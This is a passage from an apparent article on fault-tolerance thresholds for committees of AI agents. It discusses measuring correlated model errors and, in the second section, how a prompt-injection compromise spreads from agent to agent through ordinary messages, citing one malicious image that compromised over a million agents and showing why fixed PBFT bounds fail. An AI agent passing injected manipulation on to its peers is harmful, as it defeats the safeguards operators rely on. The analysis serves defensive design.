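An operator can at least measure the overlap instead of assuming it is zero. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 language models on four tasks to choose how many votes a committee should require, given the losses from wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting something. The resulting statistical model also predicted losses on held-out cases. Measuring the overlap is a better basis for choosing f than counting the models' developers, but measurements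 on ordinary cases will understate how often the models fail together on inputs an attacker has selected.

### Compromise that spreads between agents

A more serious problem for the threshold model, according to Chu, is that the number of compromised agents may grow while the system runs. Agents read one another's messages, so a manipulated agent can pass the manipulation on in its normal output, and each newly compromised agent becomes another source. Chu cites an experiment in which a single malicious image, given to one agent, eventually compromised more than a million others, with the number growing exponentially.

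Growth of this kind quickly exceeds any fixed f. A group of 100 agents running a protocol like PBFT can tolerate 33 faulty ones. If one agent is compromised and the number doubles every round, 32 are compromised after five rounds and 64 after six. Scheduled recovery would have to be faster than that, and the next message a restarted agent reads could compromise it again. Signatures do not help, because the messages do come from the agents that signed them. Chu suggests mixing model families, since a message that manipulates one may not work on another. That could slow the spread only to the extent that the families do not share the weakness.
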